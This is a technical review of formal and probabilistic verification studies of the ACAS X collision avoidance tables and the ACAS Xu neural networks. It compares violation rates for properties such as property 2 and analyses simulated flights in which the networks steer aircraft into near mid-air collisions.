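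The table also depends on a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. If the model is wrong, the advisory it was used to select may be a bad one in a real encounter. Researchers found such a case in a related table.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied run 13 of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend. For each advisory, they worked out where an intruder could be without causing a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and used a theorem prover to prove the result. They assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line, that the ownship does not turn and that its pilot follows the advisory. Then they compared these safe regions with the table at about 649 billion grid points.

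At 2.3% of the points, the table's advisory was not provably safe although another advisory was. This figure assumes the pilot takes three seconds to react. In one of these cases, the ownship was climbing and would have passed through the intruder's height without an NMAC, but the table advised it not to climb. If the pilot obeyed at once and the advisory never changed, the ownship would level off and have an NMAC about 20 seconds later. A major cause was the table's poor estimates of horizontal timing. The developers had also noticed this kind of behaviour in simulations and began to improve the timing estimates.

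Most of the 2.3% were not errors of this kind. The method assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, but the real system can change its advice every second. When Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues allowed for one correction in a later paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories…*, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly the pilot reacts and how sharply the aircraft may accelerate. They note that the designers tolerate some of the original cases because they prefer the system to wait before it disturbs the pilot.

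In some of the remaining cases, the table's advice is clearly bad under the model's assumptions. In one, the intruder is 300 feet above the ownship, and both are descending, but the intruder is descending faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the ownship's descent. By the time the pilot can respond to a second advisory, even the steepest descent the system can order is not enough to avoid an NMAC. Climbing instead would have avoided it.

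These percentages do not apply to ACAS Xu, which has different advisories and a different table. But the study shows that an optimised ACAS X table can contain real mistakes, and that the system may still be able to correct for most entries that look unsafe in isolation.

In another early analysis, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the whole system, not just its table. They used version 0.8.5 of an ACAS X prototype that also gives climb and descend advisories. Their program controlled the random events in a simulation and searched for the most likely sequence that ended in an NMAC. It found one in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters it searched. This percentage is not a collision rate, because the program deliberately steered the random events toward an NMAC. In 1.5 million ordinary simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced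 the risk of an NMAC to about 0.3% of the risk without any such system.

Many of the NMACs came from unfortunate timing. Sometimes the aircraft crossed in height while a pilot was still reacting, or one aircraft that had been flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. Usually several causes combined. The sudden climbs and dives are some evidence that a table should not rely fully on a forecast that the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time.

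Failures in this kind of test are hard to trace to a table entry, because the program under test also contains the tracking and coordination software. In some encounters with three aircraft, the problem was coordination, since the aircraft exchange messages in pairs and all three could end up with the same instruction.

An analysis that starts from the designers' own model has a different weakness: it can reveal a poor balance of costs, but it is unlikely to reveal that the model is wrong. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) used probabilistic verification, which calculates how likely unwanted events are in a model. Jeannin and colleagues object that such an analysis inherits many of the assumptions behind ACAS X, as well as errors from dividing continuous motion into steps.

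### Who can examine the tables

Most of these researchers worked with the ACAS X programme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which leads it, sponsored the work of Jeannin and colleagues and gave Lee and colleagues an official copy of the software, but no access to its internal state. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) came from the group that became the programme's independent verification team in 2013, and the development team helped choose the tasks for the 2014 probabilistic study. Boniol and colleagues cite a copy of the 2020 standard licensed to ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory where some of them work.

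Anyone can download the 45 networks and find a counterexample within seconds, but most people who do so cannot look up what the original table advises for the same input. They can therefore show that a network breaks a property, but not why. This may be one reason many papers report only the violation and call the network unsafe.

People with access to the tables could resolve much of the uncertainty without publishing a whole table. Boniol and colleagues report whether each property holds, but not the counterexamples. One counterexample to property 2 from each table that fails it, with its five costs, would show whether COC really had the highest cost. For the public networks, the developers would need to look up one counterexample for each of the 47 known violations to see whether the table behaves the same way at those inputs. Other counterexamples to the same property could still have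 different causes.

### Should the table or the requirement decide?

Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the property should count as the truth when they disagree. There is a good case for the table. It accounts for what may happen after the current second, which a property about a single advisory cannot do, and it is the reference for the system that people intend to fly. If a network is supposed to replace the table, a difference between them is an error in the network even if no written property forbids it. Katz and colleagues used the table this way when they judged the counterexample to property 8.

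We can't define the table as correct. The designers of the ACAS Xu table changed its scores because it split too many alerts, and they set out to improve the timing estimates in ACAS Xa. Both decisions make sense only if a table can fail a requirement that is independent of it.

Comparing a network with the table is therefore the right way to judge whether it is a good copy, but the safety of the advice should be tested against a requirement. The ten properties are mostly too weak for that. Properties 1 and 2 do not determine which advisory the system issues, and properties 5 to 10 may only describe what the system already did.

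The safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues are a better model for such requirements. They are derived from how aircraft move, and an entry counts as a counterexample only if a safer advisory was available. By that standard, the table's failures on property 5 would not count, because no advisory can prevent an NMAC that has already happened. The failures on property 7 could be faults if a weaker turn would have been just as safe, although an unnecessarily strong turn may be inefficient rather than unsafe.

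Such a requirement can also be used to correct the table. Jeannin and colleagues suggest giving unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty during the optimisation, penalising them in the onboard software, or checking the final advisory in flight and replacing it if necessary. The in-flight check could work equally well for a neural network, because it needs only the current situation and the proposed advisory.

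Proving in advance that a network always stays within the safe regions is harder than checking in flight, which only requires evaluating a formula once a second. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) points out that solvers of the kind used on these networks need regions described by linear conditions, while the regions that matter for collision avoidance are nonlinear. A verifier would have to approximate them with many small boxes.

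## How large are the violating regions, and would an aircraft enter them?

A verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, so its answer doesn't show how large the violating region is. The region can't be a single point, though, because a network's scores change gradually as its inputs change. If COC scores strictly worse than every other advisory at one input, it also does so at every input close enough to that one.

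The regions that violate property 2 are small. In the three networks with exact figures, COC ranks last in 0.15% of the box on N(4,9), 1.43% on N(4,3) and 2.20% on N(5,8). The box covers about 0.02% of each network's inputs, and few unmanned aircraft, if any, fly fast enough to be in it.

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues define the violation rate as the share of a box that violates the property. They also convert this rate into a count, and report at least 23,547 violating inputs on N(2,7), where an ordinary verifier returns one counterexample. They count inputs to three decimal places. A finer division would give a larger count for the same network, so only the violation rate is worth comparing.

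### Finding every violating input

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, describe how to compute the complete set of counterexamples. They represent a set of inputs as a star, which has a centre c, some basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and limits on how much of each vector one may add to the centre:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d

For property 2, c can be the middle of the box, with one vector for each of the five inputs. Setting the five multipliers, α₁ to α₅, then specifies a single encounter.

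The method passes the star through the network layer by layer. The weights and biases change the centre and the vectors but not the multipliers. If a ReLU could be either on or off, the method cuts the star in two, as does the exact method of Antal and colleagues, which also uses stars. Each half gains a limit on the multipliers that records which side of the cut it came from.

After the last layer, the scores in each star are linear functions of the multipliers that described the input. Adding the condition that COC has the highest score leaves only the multipliers of violating inputs. Scaling the original vectors by these multipliers and adding the results to the original centre gives the violating inputs.

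The complete set of counterexamples can be worked out by hand for a network with one ReLU unit. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the output is 1 − 2·ReLU(x), and a negative output is a violation. When x is negative, the unit returns zero and the output is 1, so there are no violations. When x is positive, the output is 1 − 2x, which is negative if x is above 0.5. The counterexamples are therefore all the inputs between 0.5 and 1, a quarter of the input range.

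Tran and colleagues note that the number of stars usually stays far below the theoretical maximum. Their exact method, running on several processor cores, was on average about 19 times as fast as Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks. Their faster, approximate version keeps a single star per layer. That star may contain outputs the network can't produce, so it can't give the exact set of counterexamples.

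Even with a complete set of violating inputs, calculating the percentage of the input region they fill is slow, because it requires the volumes of five-dimensional shapes with slanted sides. ProbStar, a related tool, assigns the inputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and estimates the probability that an input falls in one of these shapes. Other methods use only boxes, whose volume is the product of their side lengths.

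### Narrowing the share from both sides

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, take the second approach. Applied to property 2, their method works like this:

1. Start with the whole box. The violating share is somewhere between 0% and 100%.
2. Calculate limits on the gap between the COC score and the highest of the other four scores that hold for every input in the box.
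3. If the limits show that COC is never the worst advisory in the box, subtract the box's share from the upper bound. If they show that COC is always the worst, add the box's share to the lower bound.
4. If the limits settle neither, cut the box in two and return to step 2, taking the largest remaining boxes first.

In an invented example, a network has one input between 0 and 1 and violates the property from 0.30 to 0.40, so the true share is 10%. For simplicity, step 2 recognises every piece that is entirely safe or entirely violating.

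| Length of pieces | What step 2 settles | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 is safe | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 is safe | 0% | 25% |
| 0.125 | nothing | 0% | 25% |
| 0.0625 | 0.3125 to 0.375 violates, 0.4375 to 0.5 is safe | 6.25% | 18.75% |

Boetius and colleagues' method gives valid bounds whenever it is stopped, though they don't account for rounding errors. On N(4,3), the lower and upper bounds were 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. ProVe_SLR, an exact counter, took almost nine hours to compute the value of 1.43%.

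Marzari and colleagues use a randomized estimate instead. Their program samples some violating inputs, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count, then scales that count up to the original box. The result is close to the true share of violating inputs on average, but a single run may be far off.

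To get a reliable lower limit on the share of violating inputs, the program slightly reduces the result of each of 350 runs and keeps the lowest. A single result may exceed the true share with a probability of up to 2^−0.02, or 98.6%. The lowest exceeds it only if all 350 do, which has a probability of at most 2^−7, or less than 1%. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the violating share. The computation took about four hours per network.

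| Network | Limits with 99% confidence (Marzari and colleagues) | Bounds after one minute (Boetius and colleagues) | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,7) | 2.35–5.22% | 1.27–4.31% | – |
| N(3,1) | 1.62–4.98% | 0.88–2.74% | – |
| N(3,2) | 0–2.50% | 0.00–1.15% | – |
| N(3,3) | 0–2.54% | 0.00–0.84% | 0% (property holds) |
| N(4,3) | 1.30–3.61% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.43% |
| N(4,9) | 0.10–2.61% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.15% |
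| N(5,3) | – | 0.00–0.54% | – |
| N(5,8) | 1.96–4.65% | 1.55–3.10% | 2.20% |

If we take the lower of the two upper limits for each network, the share is at most about 5% on all 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn.

N(3,2) and N(5,3) both violate property 2, but so rarely that sampling can miss it. The tool ε-ProVe, from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), estimates the violating share of inputs from samples. In the comparison by Boetius and colleagues, its upper limit was 0.00% for both networks, the same as for N(3,3) and N(4,2), where the property holds. Marzari and colleagues left N(5,3) out of their list of violating networks but included N(3,3), where their own check with an ordinary verifier found no violation. A verifier is therefore still needed to distinguish a tiny violating region from an empty one.

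### Do the sizes fit the penalty on COC?

If the table's extra penalty on COC after a turn caused the property 2 failures, the share of the box that violates the property should match the share where the penalty applies. At the distances in the box, the penalty applies only if the intruder's direction falls within a band about 7.9 degrees wide. The intruder's movement shifts this band but doesn't widen it. The band covers 2.2% of a full circle, so a network that ranked COC last exactly where the penalty applies would violate the property in about 2.2% of the box.

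The 2.20% on N(5,8) fits this very well, and the 1.43% on N(4,3) is close. However, the penalty rule doesn't depend on τ, so under this explanation we would expect a similar share on every network, and N(4,9) has only 0.15%. A matching share also doesn't prove that the violating regions are where the explanation places them. Running the method of Boetius and colleagues could settle this, because each box that the program marks as violating has known limits on the intruder's direction.

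### What the 2026 figures measure

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, gives violation probabilities for nine networks under property 2. Their method also sorts boxes into safe, violating and undecided, but it uses sampled inputs to decide where to cut. It keeps mostly the samples whose outputs are near the boundary between safe and unsafe, then fits a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no cuts, so that the boxes tend to follow that boundary. With parallel computing, this took between 47 and 386 seconds per network, while a version that always halved the longest side had not finished after two hours.

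The paper describes property 2 as forbidding COC from being the best advisory, whereas the original property forbids it from being the worst. The meaning of the paper's probabilities depends on which condition the program tested. The results suggest that it tested the original condition and that the description is wrong. For N(1,6), where the previous advisory was COC, the method puts the unsafe probability at no more than 1.53%. If "unsafe" meant that COC was the best advisory, the network would order a turn in at least 98% of these encounters, even though the aircraft was flying straight and the intruder was slow and more than nine nautical miles away. That is very hard to believe of a system trained on a table that penalises alerts. Under the original condition, 1.53% is an unremarkable upper bound. This is an inference, but readers can check the comparison in the public code before relying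 on the figures.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with ProbStar. Their intervals are narrower overall, but ProbStar proved a higher minimum probability of violation on eight of the nine networks, and neither tool proved any violation on N(5,3). For N(3,1), their method gives 2.79% to 7.67% and ProbStar gives 3.05% to 8.61%. If both are correct, the probability of violation is between 3.05% and 7.67%.

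That range is above the upper bound of 2.74% that Boetius and colleagues proved for the same network. If both groups tested the original condition, the results do not contradict each other, because only the assumed distribution of inputs differs. Boetius and colleagues treat every input in the box as equally likely, whereas Li and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution, which gives more weight to inputs near its mean.

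Outside aviation, Boetius and colleagues tested a small network that predicts whether a person has a high income. The network passed a fairness test under a distribution that allowed negative ages, but failed when they limited the distribution to realistic values.

### How much of the input space is this?

The percentages so far are shares of property 2's box. The box limits three of the five inputs, and its share of each network's full input range is easy to calculate:

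- distance: (60,760 − 55,947.691) / 60,760 ≈ 7.9%
- ownship speed: (1,200 − 1,145) / (1,200 − 100) = 5%
- intruder speed: 60 / 1,200 = 5%

Multiplied together, these give about 0.02%, so the box contains about one in 5,000 of the inputs the network accepts. On N(5,8), 2.20% of the box violates the property, which is about four in a million of all accepted inputs. On N(4,9), the share is about three in ten million.

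Property 8's box allows any distance but limits the other four inputs. It covers 12.5% of the directions, 3.2% of the relative headings, 54.5% of the ownship speeds and 50% of the intruder speeds, so violations can make up at most about 0.11% of the inputs to N(2,9). Property 7's box sets no such limit because it covers the whole input range of N(1,9).

### Which unmanned aircraft could meet these conditions?

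Property 2 applies only if the ownship flies at 678 knots or more and the intruder at 36 knots or less (one knot is about 1.69 feet per second). The speed of sound is about 661 knots at sea level on a standard day and lower in the colder air higher up, so the ownship would normally have to be supersonic.

The large unmanned aircraft that might carry a system like ACAS Xu are much slower. An MQ-9 Reaper reaches roughly 240 knots, and an RQ-4 Global Hawk cruises at roughly 310. Even with a 150-knot tailwind, the Global Hawk would fly at only about 460 knots over the ground. Some target drones and experimental aircraft fly faster than sound, but they are unusual candidates for a system meant for shared airspace. The intruder's speed is more plausible, since a hovering helicopter, a balloon or a small drone could be slow enough.

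A violation of property 8 is more relevant to real flight than one of property 2, although far more papers discuss property 2. Property 8 applies only when both aircraft fly at 355 knots or more. This excludes the Reaper and, without a tailwind, the Global Hawk, but a fast jet-powered drone could reach that speed. The intruder could be an airliner coming up from behind at cruising speed.

Public substitutes for ACAS Xu don't help with the fast encounters. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) uses HorizontalCAS, an open-source relative. In HorizontalCAS, the ownship always flies at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots) and the intruder at 185 (about 110 knots). Property 2's conditions can't occur at these speeds, and the paper's experiments cover only property 9.

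### Why volume is not frequency

Marzari and colleagues suggest that the violation rate can be used to estimate the probability of an unsafe action. This is true if inputs are distributed uniformly over the box, but inputs from real air traffic aren't.

Distance is the simplest example. Property 2 covers 7.9% of the distances but 15% of the area around the ownship, because a ring ten miles out has more area than an equally wide ring close in. Giving the intruder's position in map coordinates instead of distance and direction would therefore nearly double the share. Every intruder that comes into range from outside must cross the outer ring that Property 2 covers. If a supersonic ownship flies towards an almost stationary intruder, the crossing takes about four seconds, or four advisories.

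The speed conditions, by contrast, may make the volume an overestimate of the chance that an aircraft meets property 2's conditions. Each covers 5% of its speed's range, but if no aircraft that carries the system reaches 678 knots, that chance is zero.

A tiny region can also matter a great deal. Property 3 covers cases where the intruder is less than 1,800 feet straight ahead and oncoming. These are some of the most dangerous situations an aircraft can be in, but they make up only about one part in 40 million of the input range by volume. A network could give terrible advice in all of them and still be right on almost all of the input range.

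The system's own advice also affects which inputs it receives. Of the 39 networks that violate property 2, 34 are used only when the previous advisory was a turn. When an intruder has just come into range, the system normally uses a network for a previous advisory of COC first, unless a second aircraft has already caused a turn. One of those COC networks must advise a turn while the intruder is still in the outer ring, or the other 34 will not be used in that encounter. N(1,2) to N(1,6) advise such turns at some inputs, since they violate property 2 themselves.

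If the violations lie in the 7.9-degree band where the penalty applies, a weak turn takes the aircraft across the whole band in about five seconds and a strong turn in less than three, so the advised turn would soon take the aircraft out of the violating region. But a left turn can also take it into the region if the intruder starts slightly to the left of the band.

### What an encounter model would add

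An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come near each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for example, has built such models from US radar records. These models generate speeds, headings and manoeuvres roughly as often as they occur in real airspace, so unusual encounters are rare in the simulations.

With such a model, one can replace the share of volume by the expected number of violating decisions per encounter:

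E = Σₜ P(xₜ ∈ V)

Here xₜ is the full situation at second t, including τ and the previous advisory, and V is the set of violating situations. The sum runs over every second of the encounter. To estimate E, one would generate encounters, let the networks steer the ownship, and test the property's condition each second. Unlike the violation rate, this calculation accounts for the speeds of real aircraft and the effect of earlier advice.

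If violations are very rare, plain simulation can only weakly limit how often they occur. If 1.5 million simulated encounters contained no violation, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about two in a million encounters contain one. Researchers could use complete counterexample sets and lists of violating boxes to concentrate the simulation on encounters that pass near those regions, then correct the result for how unlikely those encounters are.

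None of the studies that report violation rates for property 2 weights them by an encounter model. Both Marzari and colleagues and Boetius and colleagues treat all inputs in the box as equally likely. Li and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution, which is meant to represent input noise, such as sensor error, rather than the mix of traffic an aircraft meets.

The method of Boetius and colleagues accepts any distribution that assigns a computable probability to each box, including Bayesian networks, which describe how several uncertain quantities depend on one another. The Lincoln Laboratory models take this form, so one could plausibly use them to weight the violating boxes at the start of an encounter fairly easily. From the next second on, the distribution depends on what the networks advised, so finding it requires a simulation or an analysis of the whole flight.

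## Do the violations lead to collisions in flight?

The public networks steer aircraft into near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in some simulated flights. Four of these flights have published second-by-second records, and none of the four passes through a region where any of the ten properties fails. Property 2 accounts for most of the violations. It applies only at ownship speeds for which a slightly simplified version of the system has been proven to avoid every NMAC, assuming perfect sensors, perfect turns and an intruder that flies straight.

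### Flying the networks against the table

Julian and colleagues compared the single large network with its table before anyone had searched the small networks for counterexamples. They drew 1.5 million encounters from a statistical model of air traffic, added sensor noise, and weighted each encounter by how likely it was. The network had fewer NMACs than the table, gave an alert in fewer encounters (53.1% against 55.5%), and reversed the direction of a turn slightly less often.

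The small networks did worse at first. Julian and colleagues tested the updated table and three versions of the 45-network array on 10 million encounters.

| System | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First array | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| Array trained without the COC penalty | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
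| Array also trained with the onboard adjustments | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first array had about 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. Only the last array matched the table, and the paper bases its conclusion that compression does not make the system less safe on that array. The public networks are older than this work and probably resemble the first array more than the last, so the favourable result doesn't apply to them.

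Simulations like these can miss rare dangerous situations, and a network with fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) overall than the lookup table may still have some that the table would have avoided. When an NMAC does occur, the cause may be sensor noise or a sudden manoeuvre by the intruder rather than the network's advice. The 2016 encounters also concentrated on near misses, so Julian and colleagues caution that alert rates may differ in a broader mix of traffic.

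### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) assumed that the sensors are exact, that the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate as soon as it receives an advisory, and that both aircraft keep a constant speed. The intruder flies in a straight line, and so does the ownship when its advisory is COC. Pilot delay and measurement error therefore can't explain an NMAC under these conditions.

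Random flights seldom end in an NMAC, so Bak and Tran started from the NMACs and worked backwards:

1. They divided all possible NMACs into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the height difference was changing.
2. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They kept only those earlier situations in which a network really gives the advisory that leads to the NMAC.
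4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until no situations were left or the intruder was more than 60,760 feet away, beyond the system's range.

If the search gets beyond the range limit, it has found a complete flight from first contact to NMAC.

Step 3 would be very slow with exact inputs, so Bak and Tran rounded each situation to a grid before passing it to a network, which left a finite number of inputs to try. Finding an unsafe flight this way showed only that the rounded system fails. They therefore reran the flight from the same starting point on the original networks, without rounding. If the rerun was safe, they made the grid finer and searched again. The coarsest grid, with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, usually produced a confirmed NMAC in under a minute.

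### A turn back into the intruder's path

In the most troubling flight, the ownship moves at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100, both at the same height. The intruder starts about ten nautical miles away, behind the ownship and slightly to its left, on a course that will cross the ownship's track from left to right.

If the ownship flew straight, the intruder would cross about 13,000 feet behind it and then pass about 4,260 feet to its right. Instead, the networks turn the ownship right, towards the side where the intruder would pass. The last column below shows how close the aircraft would have come if the ownship had flown straight from that moment on, calculated from the positions, headings and speeds that Bak and Tran list.

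| Time | Distance to intruder | Advisory | Closest approach if the ownship now flew straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | COC | 4,260 ft |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | weak right (first turn) | 4,260 ft |
| 19 s | 42,714 ft | weak right | 2,520 ft |
| 37 s | 24,891 ft | weak right | 770 ft |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | strong right | 170 ft |
| 61 s | 254 ft | strong right | NMAC |

By the end, the ownship has turned almost 90 degrees. No single advisory in this flight is disastrous. Even after half a minute of turning, a switch to COC would have prevented the NMAC if the ownship had then held its course, but the networks never make that switch.

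The networks may have kept the aircraft turning partly because the table penalizes ending a turn while the two aircraft would still pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Before the turn, they would have passed slightly farther apart than that, but two seconds of turning reduced the distance to about 3,950 feet. If the networks learned the penalty, it made them less likely to end the turn from then on, although ending it was the safe choice. This explanation is untested, and it doesn't account for why the networks chose a right turn in the first place.

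Bak and Tran use this flight to criticise the usual way of judging such systems, which compares the number of NMACs with and without the system. A system that causes some NMACs can still do well in this comparison if it prevents many more.

### The other three flights

The final column again assumes that the ownship ignores the system and flies straight throughout.

| Flight | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Distance at first turn | Distance at the end | Without any turn |
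|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back into the path | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 54,540 ft | 254 ft | 4,260 ft |
| Turn at the edge of the range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 59,661 ft | 309 ft | 490 ft |
| Fast ownship, changing height | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 53,264 ft | 499 ft | 56,100 ft when the heights match |
| Slower intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 35,436 ft | 471 ft | 75 ft |

In one of Bak and Tran's cases, the networks ordered a right turn at the first decision after the intruder came within range, and the aircraft still had a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Their record suggests that the ownship turned too far. After 14 seconds of turning, it was flying at right angles to the intruder's path, which was the quickest way to get clear of that path. Had it flown straight from there, the aircraft would have passed about 1,180 feet apart. Instead it kept turning, by 102 degrees in all, until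 it was flying in nearly the same direction as the intruder. Bak and Tran suggest a different cause, that the range is too short for such a slow ownship.

In the case with a fast ownship and changing height, the aircraft start 75 seconds before they lose vertical separation, and the intruder crosses from the left. Without any advice, they would be more than nine nautical miles apart when their heights matched. The networks turn the ownship right for 70 seconds, which brings it alongside the intruder just as the vertical separation runs out. Bak and Tran think the ownship could have escaped by not turning right in the last few seconds. The geometry supports this, since flying straight for the final seven seconds and afterwards would have kept the aircraft at least 640 feet apart.

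This is the least certain of the four results. The final distance is only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit. Bak and Tran's list of τ values also contains 50 seconds where the networks have 40, so for ten of the decisions their simulation used the network for a neighbouring value of τ. The correct networks may give the same advice, but this can't be confirmed from what has been published. The error doesn't affect the other three flights, in which τ is always 0.

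**Slower intruder.** This flight has the most ordinary speeds, about 66 knots for the ownship and 231 for the intruder. The aircraft begin on a collision course. The networks give no turn advisory until the intruder is within 35,436 feet, then advise a weak left turn for 86 seconds. By the end of that turn, the intruder is almost directly behind the ownship. As the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, the advisory changes to strong right and stays there until the NMAC. If the weak left turn had continued, the aircraft would have missed each other by about 700 feet.

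Bak and Tran suspect the problem comes from how the networks receive the intruder's direction. The angle θ runs from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends mean "directly behind". When the advisory changed, θ went from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. The intruder's direction from the ownship had changed by only 1.3 degrees, but the network's input had jumped across almost its entire range.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a system that treats left and right alike also has a good reason to change its turn direction near that line, where the intruder moves from one side to the other. Anyone with the public networks could test which explanation is right by placing the intruder directly behind and running N(2,1) twice, with θ at −180 degrees and then at 180, which describe the same situation. If the scores differ, the network is reacting to the format of the input.

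### How often the networks fail

To see whether ordinary simulation would have found these flights, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, with the same ideal sensors and turns. When both aircraft flew at the same height, a batch contained 17.07 NMACs on average, or about 11 per million encounters. When the height difference was changing, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about seven in all 150 million encounters.

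These numbers mean little without knowing how many NMACs would have occurred with no system at all. Bak and Tran don't report that, but one can estimate it. The intruder starts about 62,000 feet away in a random direction, so if both aircraft fly straight, the chance that they pass within 500 feet of each other is

arcsin(500 / 62,000) / π ≈ 0.26%

or about 3,850 encounters per batch at the same height. The simulation checks the distance only once a second and would miss some of these, but it would still record thousands. By this estimate, the networks prevented more than 99% of the NMACs in level flight.

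In the level encounters that ended in an NMAC, the intruder flew at 998 feet per second on average and the ownship at 133. This makes sense, because a slow aircraft can't move far out of a fast one's way, but it is the opposite of the description in the paper's text, according to which most of the failures had a slow intruder and a fast ownship. The fastest ownship in the random level NMACs flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882.

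Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, repeated the experiment with a million flights per test. When positions, headings and speeds were random and the intruder flew straight, 0.0008% of the level flights (eight per million) ended in an NMAC, which is close to the earlier result. (A caption describes the figures as numbers per million, but they only make sense as percentages.) When the intruder turned steadily throughout the flight, the rate rose to between 0.04% and 0.06%. The networks aren't necessarily at fault in those extra cases, because a much faster aircraft that keeps turning can be impossible to avoid.

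Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounded inputs never fails when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, whatever the intruder's speed. With a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they checked 3.7 million sets of NMACs in about 32 minutes and could not trace any of them back to a starting position. The proof does not cover the original networks, which could still fail in principle.

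### Do these flights enter the violating regions?

Bak and Tran don't mention it, but their proof for fast ownships implies that no flight that violates property 2 can end in an NMAC in the rounded system, as long as there is one intruder that flies straight and the sensors and turns are perfect. Property 2 applies only when the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and all of those speeds are within the range they proved safe. Their aircraft never change speed, so any flight that enters property 2's box is in that range throughout. The result is slightly less certain for encounters with changing height, because the list of τ contains a wrong value.

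The four recorded flights can be compared with the boxes directly.

| Property and networks that violate it | What the box requires | Why the four flights are outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 2, on 39 networks | ownship at 1,145 ft/s or more, intruder at 60 ft/s or less | the fastest ownship flies at 964 ft/s and the slowest intruder at 390 |
| 3 and 4, on N(1,7) to N(1,9) | intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, straight ahead, previous advisory COC | whenever the intruder is that close, it is behind the ownship, which is already turning |
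| 7, on N(1,9) | τ of 100 s, previous advisory COC | τ never exceeds 75 s |
| 8, on N(2,9) | τ of 100 s, previous advisory weak left, both aircraft at 600 ft/s or more, intruder behind on a similar heading | three ownships are too slow, and the fourth flight has the wrong τ and previous advisory |

The flight with the fast ownship comes closest to meeting the conditions of a violated property. For six seconds near the end, its speeds and angles satisfy the conditions of property 8, but its vertical separation and previous advisory do not, because only 7 to 12 seconds remain until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory is weak right.

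The flights fall outside the box for property 7 only because of τ, since the box has no other limits. An encounter that begins with more than 90 seconds of vertical separation normally starts on N(1,9), the network that violates the property. An unnecessary strong turn then could lead to trouble later, as the early turn in the fast-ownship flight did. None of the published flights begins that way, so it is not known whether this happens.

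Several of the networks whose advice leads these aircraft into an NMAC, such as N(3,1) and N(5,1), violate property 2, but at inputs that don't occur in these flights. Repairing all 47 known violations without changing any other advice would therefore leave the four flight paths and their four NMACs unchanged.

The title of Bak and Tran's paper attributes the failures to compression, but they didn't test the original table in the same encounters. The table also led to NMACs in simulations by Julian and colleagues. If the penalty on COC explains why the networks hold their turns too long, the table probably does the same, and a network that copied it perfectly would fail too. If the jump in θ explains the failure in the flight with the slower intruder, that failure is specific to the network. Someone with the original table could check whether it also fails by running it from the same four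 starting positions.

Bak and Tran always issue the advisory with the lowest raw score, without the real system's onboard adjustments to the scores or its averaging over several estimates of the situation. Those steps could have prevented some of these NMACs or caused others.

### Other proofs about whole flights

Other groups have proved that the networks are safe in more limited conditions, without rounding the inputs. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) fixed the ownship's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, with both aircraft at the same height. The intruder appeared only 8,000 feet away, much later than the networks would normally detect it. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 small sets and calculated outer limits on where the aircraft could go from each.

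After 12 days, 90.3% of the starting situations had been proved safe. The rest are undecided, because the outer limits used in the proofs include paths that the aircraft can't fly. The proofs failed most often when the intruder approached from ahead and to one side, where they covered only about 75% of cases.

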